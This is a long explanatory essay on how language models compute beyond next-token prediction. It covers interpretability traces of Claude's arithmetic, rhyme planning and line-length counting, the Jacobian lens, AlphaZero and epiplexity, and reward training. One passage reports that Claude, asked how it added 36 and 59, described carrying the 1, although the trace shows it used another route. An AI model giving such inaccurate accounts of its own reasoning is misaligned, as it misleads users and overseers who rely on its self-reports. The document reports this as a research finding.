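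Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The substitute model reuses the original's attention, so it can't explain why attention went where it did. Some interventions also worked only at unnatural strengths. For example, the team had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength to make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym. They describe their examples as existence proofs. A traced circuit can refute the claim that language models never compute in a certain way, but it doesn't show how often they do.

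### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku has to answer the prompt "36+59=" without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two parallel pathways, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that computes its last digit.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Second number | near 57 | ends in 9 |
| Both numbers | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
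| Sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The labels for rough size are approximate because each of these features responds to a range of numbers. Suppose "near 92" covers 88 to 97. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and here it is 95. A much wider range would include two, such as 85 and 95, so the rough pathway has to be accurate to within about five.

Children learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1 into the tens column. The two pathways don't need to carry. The tens digits alone add up to 8, but the estimate is based on both whole numbers, so it already points to the nineties.

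When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools and said it had "carried the 1". They traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features active as before. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learned to add by a separate route. The stochastic parrot theory therefore fits Claude's explanation better than it fits the way Claude calculated the answer.

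The features for 6 + 9 are also active in text that contains no visible sum. In one list of references, the model has to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same features were active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45.

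The last-digit pathway does rely on memory, much as most adults know that 6 and 9 make 15 without counting. But a table of digit pairs has only 100 entries, while there are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the model uses the same 100 entries for citations and star tables. The claim about the mechanism is right that Claude has memorised something, but Claude has memorised a small, reusable part of arithmetic rather than how often "95" follows "36+59=".

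Nikankin and colleagues reached a related conclusion about other language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They traced arithmetic to units that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. Many such heuristics together accounted for most of the models' accuracy, so the team concluded that the models used neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers. Claude's pathways look similar, and both differ from the modular addition network, which used one trigonometric method for every pair. The work on Othello-GPT also raised the question of whether a set of heuristics can amount to an algorithm. For two-digit sums, at least, one could teach a child to combine an estimate within five with the correct last digit, which always gives the right answer.

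### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could do this by writing a plausible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word, which is what the researchers expected to find.

At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Claude tended to end the second line with "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

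The rest of the line changed too. "Like a" prepares the reader for a comparison with an animal, and in the graph the "rabbit" features raised the probability of "like". Without them, Claude wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". The same interventions had no effect at any other token in the prompt, so the model seems to keep its candidates at the line break.

The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. But in the poems they traced, the researchers found features for planned words only about half the time. The substitute may have lacked features for the other words, or Claude may sometimes improvise.

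Next-token training can reward this kind of planning. A poet who is aiming for "rabbit" will choose earlier words that lead up to it, so a predictor that has narrowed the ending down to "rabbit" or "habit" can give better probabilities for "like" than one that hasn't. The interventions show that Claude's estimate of the next word depends on a candidate for a word several tokens away. A sceptic can still correctly say that Claude is only estimating what a poet would write next, but that describes its objective rather than its mechanism.

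### Steering rhymes in 23 other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that the Claude study offers a few persuasive examples from a single closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. They used a much simpler technique to test 23 models whose weights are public, ranging in size from 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyming sounds. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged its activity at the end of 85 lines with each of these two sounds and took the difference between the averages. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activity at one token of a new line ending in "-ing". After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one version of Gemma 2 normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most of the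 models rhymed with the new sound about as often as they rhymed without the change, and only models that already rhymed poorly did much worse.

To test whether the words in the middle of a line make its rhyme more likely, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had models complete what was left. A couplet rhyming "brick" with "trick", for example, became "And stood for years, enduring every". Nothing showed that the line came from a poem, so the models had only its wording to go on. All of them still produced the original rhyming sound more often than chance.

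The team also tried questions whose answers needed "a" or "an". When a question suggested the answer "an eye", steering the model towards "heart" made it more likely to write "a", even though it hadn't yet written the noun. This happened in every model they tested.

In the rhyming tests, most of the models responded only when the researchers changed the activity at the last word of the first line, whereas Claude responded to a change at the line break. A change at the last word may only alter which sound the model registers there, much as if the poem had begun with a different line. If so, the result shows that the sound influences the second line well before its end, but not that the model has already picked a word. The questions are better evidence of that, because they don't contain the answer. Two of the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, could also be steered at the line break.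 In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the information about the rhyme to later positions. Copying only their activity from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect on the next word in the four couplets the team examined.

### Counting characters in a line

In a page of text with a fixed width, the line breaks depend on arithmetic. A line break is a token, so a language model has to predict it like any other. The last few words hardly help, since a break can follow almost any word. The model has to work out how many characters the line already has, how long lines on this page usually are, and whether the next word will fit.

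The Anthropic team that traced the sums and rhymes also studied how Claude counts the characters in a line. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a rough account of their result in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Claude represents the counts along a curve that winds through six dimensions, something like a spiral staircase, and compares the current count with the expected length of the line by rotating one such curve relative to another. The curve is a compromise between two simpler schemes. If the model used a separate direction in its activity for each possible count, a line of 100 characters would need 100 directions. If it used one direction and let the activity grow with the count, neighbouring counts would be too hard to tell apart.

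Predicting a line break is literally next-token prediction, but the model does it by keeping a running count and comparing that count with a limit. It learned to do this from text, without being told to count.

### Words the model could say but doesn't

Tracing features requires a substitute network that takes a lot of compute to build. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system would change if each input changed slightly. The team computed these tables for the effect of Claude's internal activity on its current and later output, then averaged them over 1,000 prompts. For each token in the vocabulary, the average gives a direction in the model's activity that tends to make it say that token at some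 point. The team can then list, at any moment, the words the model is most disposed to say, whether or not it ever says them.

Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model answers 8 when given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through its layers, "spider" appears in the list, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

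The direction for "spider" might work only because it contains a little of "8". To check this, the team also swapped the answers directly. If the spider direction worked only because of the "8" in it, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth in the network. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer.

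The same method produced a second case of planning in verse. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model normally writes "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" appears in the list at the start of the line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word "morning" comes before the rhyme, so the planned ending again influenced the words leading up to it.

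For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 had 21, then 42, then 49 at the top of the list at successively later layers. A person would calculate them in the same order.

Only some of what the model does depends on these words. Gurnee and colleagues showed it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Line breaks gave a similar result. While the model was continuing a text, its character count didn't appear in the list, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the break. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

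The team also removed the ten most active of these directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Most predictions on ordinary text changed little, as did scores on multiple-choice questions. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions nearly to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell far less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

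This division gives the statistical description some support, since much everyday prediction evidently doesn't need an inferred concept such as "spider". But prediction without such concepts isn't necessarily frequency matching. Counting the characters in a line, for example, is a calculation that doesn't use them either.

The lens has limits that its developers acknowledge. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and the directions it picks out account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. A swap can therefore fail because the lens missed the relevant representation. Neel Nanda, who leads a rival team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open model in a commentary that Anthropic invited.

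### A job, or a description of the worker

Alexander discusses line breaks as part of a wider argument that "next-token predictor" describes what shaped a system, not how it works. He compares AI networks with human brains. Evolution selected human genes for reproduction, and the genes built a brain that learns. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. Similarly, AI companies design networks for profit, and the networks learn by predicting tokens.

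Alexander argues that in both cases, the process that shaped the system doesn't describe its individual thoughts. A person solving an equation isn't thinking about having children, though evolution selected her ancestors for having them. She also doesn't experience the equation as a prediction of sensory input. By the same reasoning, training on tokens doesn't mean a model answers a question by looking up which tokens tend to go together.

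This analogy illustrates the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner identified. The traced circuits support the argument against it, because training on tokens produced a character count, an estimate of a sum and a candidate rhyme, and the phrase "next-token prediction" describes none of them. But the argument can't show what is inside any particular model, since it applies equally well to a bigram table, which is just a list of frequencies.

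Alexander goes further and says that the processes inside people and AIs both look like "good, normal thinking". His example is a person who does arithmetic by carrying the one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described this method, but the trace shows that it hadn't used it. The comparison depends on whether the arithmetic is written out or done instantly, because a model that writes out its working may well carry the one, and a person who answers instantly may not.

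The comparison with brains also relies on predictive coding, a theory of how the brain learns that is much less certain than a language model's training objective. Astral Codex Ten calls the two closely but not exactly analogous, and says that its account of a child learning addition by predicting her teacher's next word is oversimplified. The essay also cites research that found doughnut-shaped patterns in brain cells that track location, as a counterpart to Claude's spirals. Both are odd ways of encoding a quantity, but this doesn't show that brains and language models compute the same way.

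Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that the words their lens finds in Claude play a role similar to that of the shared workspace in the global workspace theory of consciousness. In that theory, many specialised brain processes run unconsciously, and a person becomes aware of a piece of information when the workspace makes it available to all of them. The team takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

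Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, though Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory and so aren't neutral about its success. They also list large differences between Claude and the brain. Signals in the brain circulate through loops that keep a thought active, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Claude has no body, and a conversation doesn't change its weights, so it forms no lasting memories of its own. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that human thoughts also take the form of images, sounds and planned movements, whereas Claude's workspace consists almost entirely of words.

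Dehaene and Naccache do see a human parallel in the addition example. Psychologists have documented many cases where people sincerely misdescribe how they reached a decision, much as Claude's explanation wrongly described carrying the 1.

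## AlphaZero and the Game of Life, where computation yields knowledge

AlphaZero, a program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without seeing any human games. This rules out a reply that a defender of the claim about abilities can always make about Claude, which is that its skills were already somewhere in the enormous amount of human writing it learned from.

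### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, the search program explores hundreds of continuations, favouring moves to which the network gives high probabilities and using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The share of the search devoted to each move becomes that move's new probability. These new probabilities are usually better than the network's original ones because the search has looked ahead.

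AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The training program then adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's and its predicted result closer to the actual one. The improved network makes later searches stronger, which gives the network better targets to train on.

Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a quiet rook move 5%. The search finds that the capture loses the queen three moves later, and 70% of the search goes to the rook move. Training then raises the network's probability for the rook move towards 70%. In later games the network gives such moves a higher probability from the start, so the search can look further ahead.

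In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's researchers report that AlphaZero, given only the rules and starting from random play, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. It convincingly defeated a world-champion program in each game. They also report that Stockfish, its chess opponent, examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined only 80,000.

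The knowledge didn't come from programmers either. Earlier champion chess programs relied on evaluation rules that experts had refined over decades, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues note in the journal version of the work. Nobody had found such rules that worked well for Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). The first strong Go program, AlphaGo, initially learned from databases of human games. AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which had also learned by self-play.

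The claim about the objective fits AlphaZero quite well. Training lowers the cross-entropy between the network's move probabilities and those produced by the search, so the network does estimate probabilities from data. But AlphaZero generated that data itself, starting with random games. It improved through calculation, since the search worked out consequences of the rules and the rules determined who had won.

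### Why AlphaZero should have learned nothing

Two standard results in information theory seem to imply that this process adds no information. The first is the data processing inequality. Let W be something you want to know, X your data about it, and Y anything you compute from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a photograph is too blurred to show a number plate, for example, no program can recover the number from that photograph alone. A related rule says that a deterministic program's output can't have more entropy than its input. AlphaZero's random choices can come from a pseudorandom number generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a short seed. With a 256-bit seed and everything else fixed, the trained weights have an entropy of at most 256 bits.

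The second result concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can compute them. AlphaZero's weights take up megabytes, but by this measure, too, they contain little information, because the rules of chess, the training program and the seed are short and are enough to regenerate them.

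Finzi, Qiu and colleagues reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would not need AlphaZero, because it could find the best move by playing out every possible game of chess from the rules. For anyone else, having a description of the training program is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips. Similarly, mathematicians learn something when they prove a new theorem, even though it follows from axioms that fit on a page.

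This answer doesn't contradict the classical theorems, since computation can add knowledge only of what the starting information already implies. For example, AlphaZero could not learn a stranger's birthday however long it played against itself, because the rules of chess don't determine it.

### Dividing information into structure and noise

Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information for an observer with a time limit, T. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, and choose the program P* that minimises

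length of P + expected value of log₂ [1 / P(X)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the program. The second is the number needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities, which is the cross-entropy loss added up over the whole dataset. For the program that minimizes their sum, the first term is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer can extract in the time available, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

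Here is an invented example with four candidate programs:

| Program | Its length in bits | Bits to encode the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as random | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses many regularities | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
| Memorises most of the data | 900,000 | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Simulates the source exactly, but slowly | 2,000 | 600,000 | 602,000 |

If the time limit excludes the slow simulation, the second program gives the shortest total description, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. If the limit allows the simulation, the epiplexity falls to 2,000 bits, so an observer with less time can need a longer program.

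Pseudorandom numbers show how much the time limit matters. A good generator can expand a short seed into a very long string whose ordinary entropy is no greater than the seed's. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to practical amounts of computation (formally, polynomial time), the string's time-bounded entropy is almost its full length and its epiplexity is close to constant. To this observer, the output of a deterministic program looks highly random and contains almost nothing to learn. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that secure generators exist.

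### Reading epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers use neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into them. In their method, a sender and a receiver would start with identical untrained networks. The sender would encode the first token using its network's probabilities and send it, both networks would train on that token, and the process would repeat for the rest of the data. The receiver would end up with the data and the same trained network as the sender. To estimate the information in the network, the researchers take the total number of bits sent and subtract the number needed to encode the data if the final network had been used from the start.

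On a graph of the loss during training, this estimate is the area between the curve and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits to 3 over a million tokens, the area is 2.5 million bits. If it falls steadily from 8 bits to zero within the first thousand tokens, as it might on repetitive data, the area is 4,000 bits. On pure noise the loss never falls, so the area is zero.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The rules are about equally simple, but the results differed greatly:

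- Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the models learned almost at once, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- Under Rule 30 the loss made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was negligible.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that are partly predictable, and the loss kept falling slowly, which gave high epiplexity.

The area under the curve is a rough estimate. If a network is badly tuned and learns slowly, the area is larger even though the network hasn't learned more, so the researchers have to optimise the training settings first. They also use a stricter method, which adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a teacher network and a student that learns from the teacher's output. The area method usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

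### More than the process that made the data

Finzi and colleagues argue that a predictor with limited computing power may need procedures that the process generating its data never uses. They are responding to what they call the paradox that likelihood modelling is "merely distribution matching". Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true ones, which seems to imply that a model can at best copy the process that generated its data, and that a simple process can teach it only something simple.

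Their first experiment hides part of the input to Rule 30. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) is 1. Suppose the cell is 1, its right neighbour is 0, and its left neighbour is hidden. The second condition holds, so the new value is the opposite of the hidden cell's value. A predictor can only guess until it sees the new value. It can then deduce the hidden cell and use it to predict other cells.

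In the experiment, a program ran the rule for four steps on 32 random cells, and a language model had to predict the result without seeing the first h cells. The program had the complete row and only ran the rule forwards, while the model had to infer the missing cells from the part of the result it had already seen. The model's loss approached h bits, the lowest possible, and the estimated epiplexity grew with h. But the computation required grew exponentially, as one would expect if the model was testing all 2ʰ possibilities and eliminating the ones that didn't fit.

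A second experiment gave the model a much easier inference. The researchers generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of transition probabilities, which says how likely each symbol is to follow each other symbol. They made a new table for each sequence and printed it before the sequence, with the probabilities for some symbols removed. The generating program just looked up the current symbol and drew the next one. To predict as well as possible, a model had to use the printed probabilities where it could and estimate the missing ones from the transitions so far.

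The trained models reached the loss that this combination allows. They first learned to use the printed table and later learned to estimate the missing probabilities. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was missing, because the model then needed both methods. One method was enough when the table was printed in full or not at all.

The extra procedure here estimates probabilities by counting. But the model couldn't have stored the counts during training, since every sequence had a new table. It had learned how to count in a new context, which the generating program never does. Tracking belief states in a hidden Markov process is similar, because the predictor has to infer which state the process is in, a step the process itself doesn't need.

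### Moving objects in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Nothing in these rules refers to objects or movement. Yet a certain group of five live cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Other patterns stay still, blink or produce gliders.

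Suppose you want to know where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps. Simulating a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 squares takes 16 billion cell updates. If you know that a glider moves one square diagonally every 4 steps, you can divide 4,000 by 4 and move the pattern 1,000 squares. To predict a busier grid, you would also need to know the other common patterns and what happens when they collide. This knowledge takes far more space to write down than Conway's rules, but it lets you predict the grid far faster than simulating every step.

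An observer with enough computing power can apply the rules 4,000 times and never needs the concept of a glider. Finzi and colleagues use this difference between observers to define emergence. Roughly, a system shows emergence when two observers with different computing power find equal structure in a single step, but over many steps the one with less computing power finds more, by a margin that keeps growing with the size of the system. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

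Instead, the researchers tested Rule 54, which also produces gliders. One kind of model predicted a late state directly, while another wrote out the states in between. With small computing budgets the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think the direct model had learned to recognise gliders and collisions, while the step-by-step model had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. They infer this from the description lengths, and interventions of the kind used on Othello-GPT could test it more directly.

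The trade-off may also help explain Othello-GPT's hundreds of local rules, since the network has too few layers to update the board move by move. A large set of rules applied in parallel takes longer to describe than a short program for Othello, but it needs fewer steps to run. On this view, a messy mechanism doesn't necessarily mean that a network has merely memorised its data.

### What epiplexity leaves open

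No sustained critique of epiplexity seems to have appeared. Its inventors and researchers who have used it identified most of its known limitations. Finzi and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of its size, which is very slow growth. They think there is probably no general limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data, but they have not proved it.

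Epiplexity also measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is useful. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final board, and the other gave the final board first. The board-first format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, presumably because the model had to infer how the game had reached that position. After fine-tuning, models trained on this format were better at judging which side was ahead but no better at chess puzzles.

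In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) describe the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as "largely untested". They found a correlation of 0.88, but across only five collections of text and with borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). When they chose training text to increase epiplexity, models with 1.3 billion weights averaged 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% without selection. These differences are in the predicted direction but small.

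Epiplexity also depends on what the learner receives. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A model that sees only the simulated prices may have to learn how falling prices force investors to sell. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can fall sharply. The chess experiment shows that a dataset has no single correct format, so a researcher could try several and report the one that makes the data look most structured.

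Self-play doesn't guarantee new knowledge either. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measured epiplexity while language models trained on problems they had generated. With rewards alone, the models didn't keep improving. Making the problem-writing model larger could also make its problems less informative. AlphaZero had two advantages. The rules of its games determine each result unambiguously, and because it plays against itself, its opponent gets stronger as it does.

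### Predicting text and writing it

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about language models three years before the work on epiplexity. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A model trained on human text might therefore become more capable than the people who wrote it, though many people assume it can't.

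His clearest example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled code called a hash. Computing the hash is easy, but recovering the text from it is meant to be practically impossible. Suppose a web page prints a hash followed by the text it came from. Whoever wrote the page chose the text, ran the function and put the result first. A model that reads from left to right gets the hash first, so it would have to recover the text from the hash to predict it. Similarly, if a page lists the product of two large primes before the primes themselves, the model would have to factor the product to predict them.

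Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist reports a result after running the experiment, but a model has to predict that result from the description of the method. It also has to predict the mistakes people make. Finzi and colleagues cite an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, of a detective novel that is about to name the murderer. The author may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues, but a reader has to infer the name from the clues.

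Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than being human. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic accuses him of defending a modest claim about the training task while promoting a bolder one about the models themselves. Commenters also discuss the level of performance, since predicting text well enough to function as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting all of it perfectly. The claim that still holds is that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Yudkowsky's defenders say this was his point all along.

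That is correct, and it refutes the argument that human text must impose a human ceiling. But it doesn't show that training will find an ideal predictor's abilities. Yudkowsky himself says the models obviously won't factor large numbers. In Finzi and colleagues' terms, a hash followed by a random password is almost pure time-bounded entropy. A perfect predictor would do better by breaking the hash, but a feasible one has nothing to learn from such pages, however many it reads. A model can recover hidden cells in Rule 30, but even this soon takes too much computation as the number of hidden cells grows.

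Between these extremes are regularities that a model could learn but that the writers never noticed. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post in the newsletter *AGI Friday*, gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of a new disease they don't understand, recording, for instance, that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model would predict the fever from the earlier notes better if it learned how the disease progresses, which none of the doctors knows.

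The newsletter also says that as the model's predictions improve, it at some point builds a theory of the disease and can predict which medicine will help. The planetary orbit network is a counterexample to the first claim, since it predicted positions very accurately without learning a law of gravitation. Judea Pearl's argument applies to the second claim, because notes on who took a medicine and who recovered may not be enough to tell whether the medicine works.

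## Reasoning models trained by reward, and their results in mathematics

Yudkowsky's argument is about models trained only to predict text. The models that recently solved open problems in mathematics went through a further stage, in which developers scored the models' answers and adjusted the weights to raise the scores. The claim about the objective no longer holds in its original form in that stage. The claim about abilities becomes easier to test, because a score can favour an answer that appears nowhere in the training text.

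### From likelihood to reward

Training by reward is called reinforcement learning, and the reward can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. This model scores each answer. If one answer scores d points higher than another, the usual formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) that people prefer it, which is 73% for a one-point difference and 95% for three points. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or running code on test cases. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

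In one common method, the model writes several answers, say eight, to the same question. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training program makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. Nobody has to supply a worked solution for the model to imitate. But if all eight answers are wrong, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

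Pretraining maximises the average log probability that the model gives to real text. Reward training typically maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. The number β sets the price of moving. This penalty keeps the model from abandoning ordinary language for strange strings that happen to score well, though some developers leave it out. With the penalty, the best possible model has a simple form:

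π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(reward/β)

Suppose in some context web pages name Sydney as the capital of Australia 60% of the time, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 10%, and the starting model has learned these frequencies. A program rewards only the right answer, Canberra, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 60% | 0 | 1 | 20.6% |
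| Canberra | 30% | 1 | 7.39 | 76.0% |
| Melbourne | 10% | 0 | 1 | 3.4% |

The new probabilities are the starting ones multiplied by the factors and rescaled to add up to 1. A model with these probabilities scores 0.54 on the objective. The starting model scores 0.30, and a model that always answered Canberra would score 0.40 because of the penalty. If β were 0.1, the best model would answer Canberra more than 99.9% of the time.

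Sydney is still six times as probable as Melbourne because both receive the same reward. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence, so a defender of the statistical description could say that reward training also updates estimates. But the reward depends on what the developers want and isn't evidence about what people write.

### What the probabilities mean afterwards

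The model's probabilities are now a policy, meaning a rule for how often to give each answer. Its 76% for Canberra is a bad forecast of what the next web page will say, because pages in this example still say Sydney 60% of the time. The model's cross-entropy on such pages has risen from 1.30 bits to 1.97. The 76% also doesn't measure how strongly the evidence favours Canberra, since a different β would have produced a different number from the same facts and text.

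OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) measured one effect of this change. On a multiple-choice exam, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after post-training. That result comes from one older model and mostly reflects training on human preferences, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current reasoning models.

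A reward can also favour calibration. Suppose the model states its confidence, and the reward subtracts the square of the gap between that confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average if it says 70%, and 0.30 if it says 100%. Damani and colleagues used a reward of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and reported that it improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary reward training made calibration worse.

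A model's stated confidence is not the same as the probability it assigns to a token, and researchers disagree about whether either one measures what the model takes to be true. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that all the main methods of measuring this are unreliable. A model's reported confidence varies from one sample to the next, and its consistency over repeated trials depends on user-controlled settings. Token probabilities are also a problem because many different strings can express the same proposition.

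### Does reward training add abilities?

The formula for the best model only multiplies probabilities that the starting model already had, which suggests that reward training can't produce anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Here is an invented example with two problems:

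| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 40% | 2% | 21% | 99.7% |
| After | 95% | 0.01% | 47.5% | 51.3% |

Training more than doubled the model's success rate when it had a single attempt. Training nearly halved the rate when the model had 256 attempts, because the model became reliable on A and almost stopped solving B.

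Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared reward-trained models with their base models (models that have only been pretrained). They tested several families of models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models did better with many. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and can't exceed what it could already do. They found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, can add new ways of reasoning.

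The claim that a model trained by reward can't exceed its base model needs a qualification. A language model gives every possible string some probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually produce a correct solution to any problem that has one. The dispute is about which problems a model can solve in a practical number of attempts.

*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. After more than 2,000 training steps on a broad mix of tasks, a model with 1.5 billion weights solved some problems that its base model had failed to solve in every attempt.

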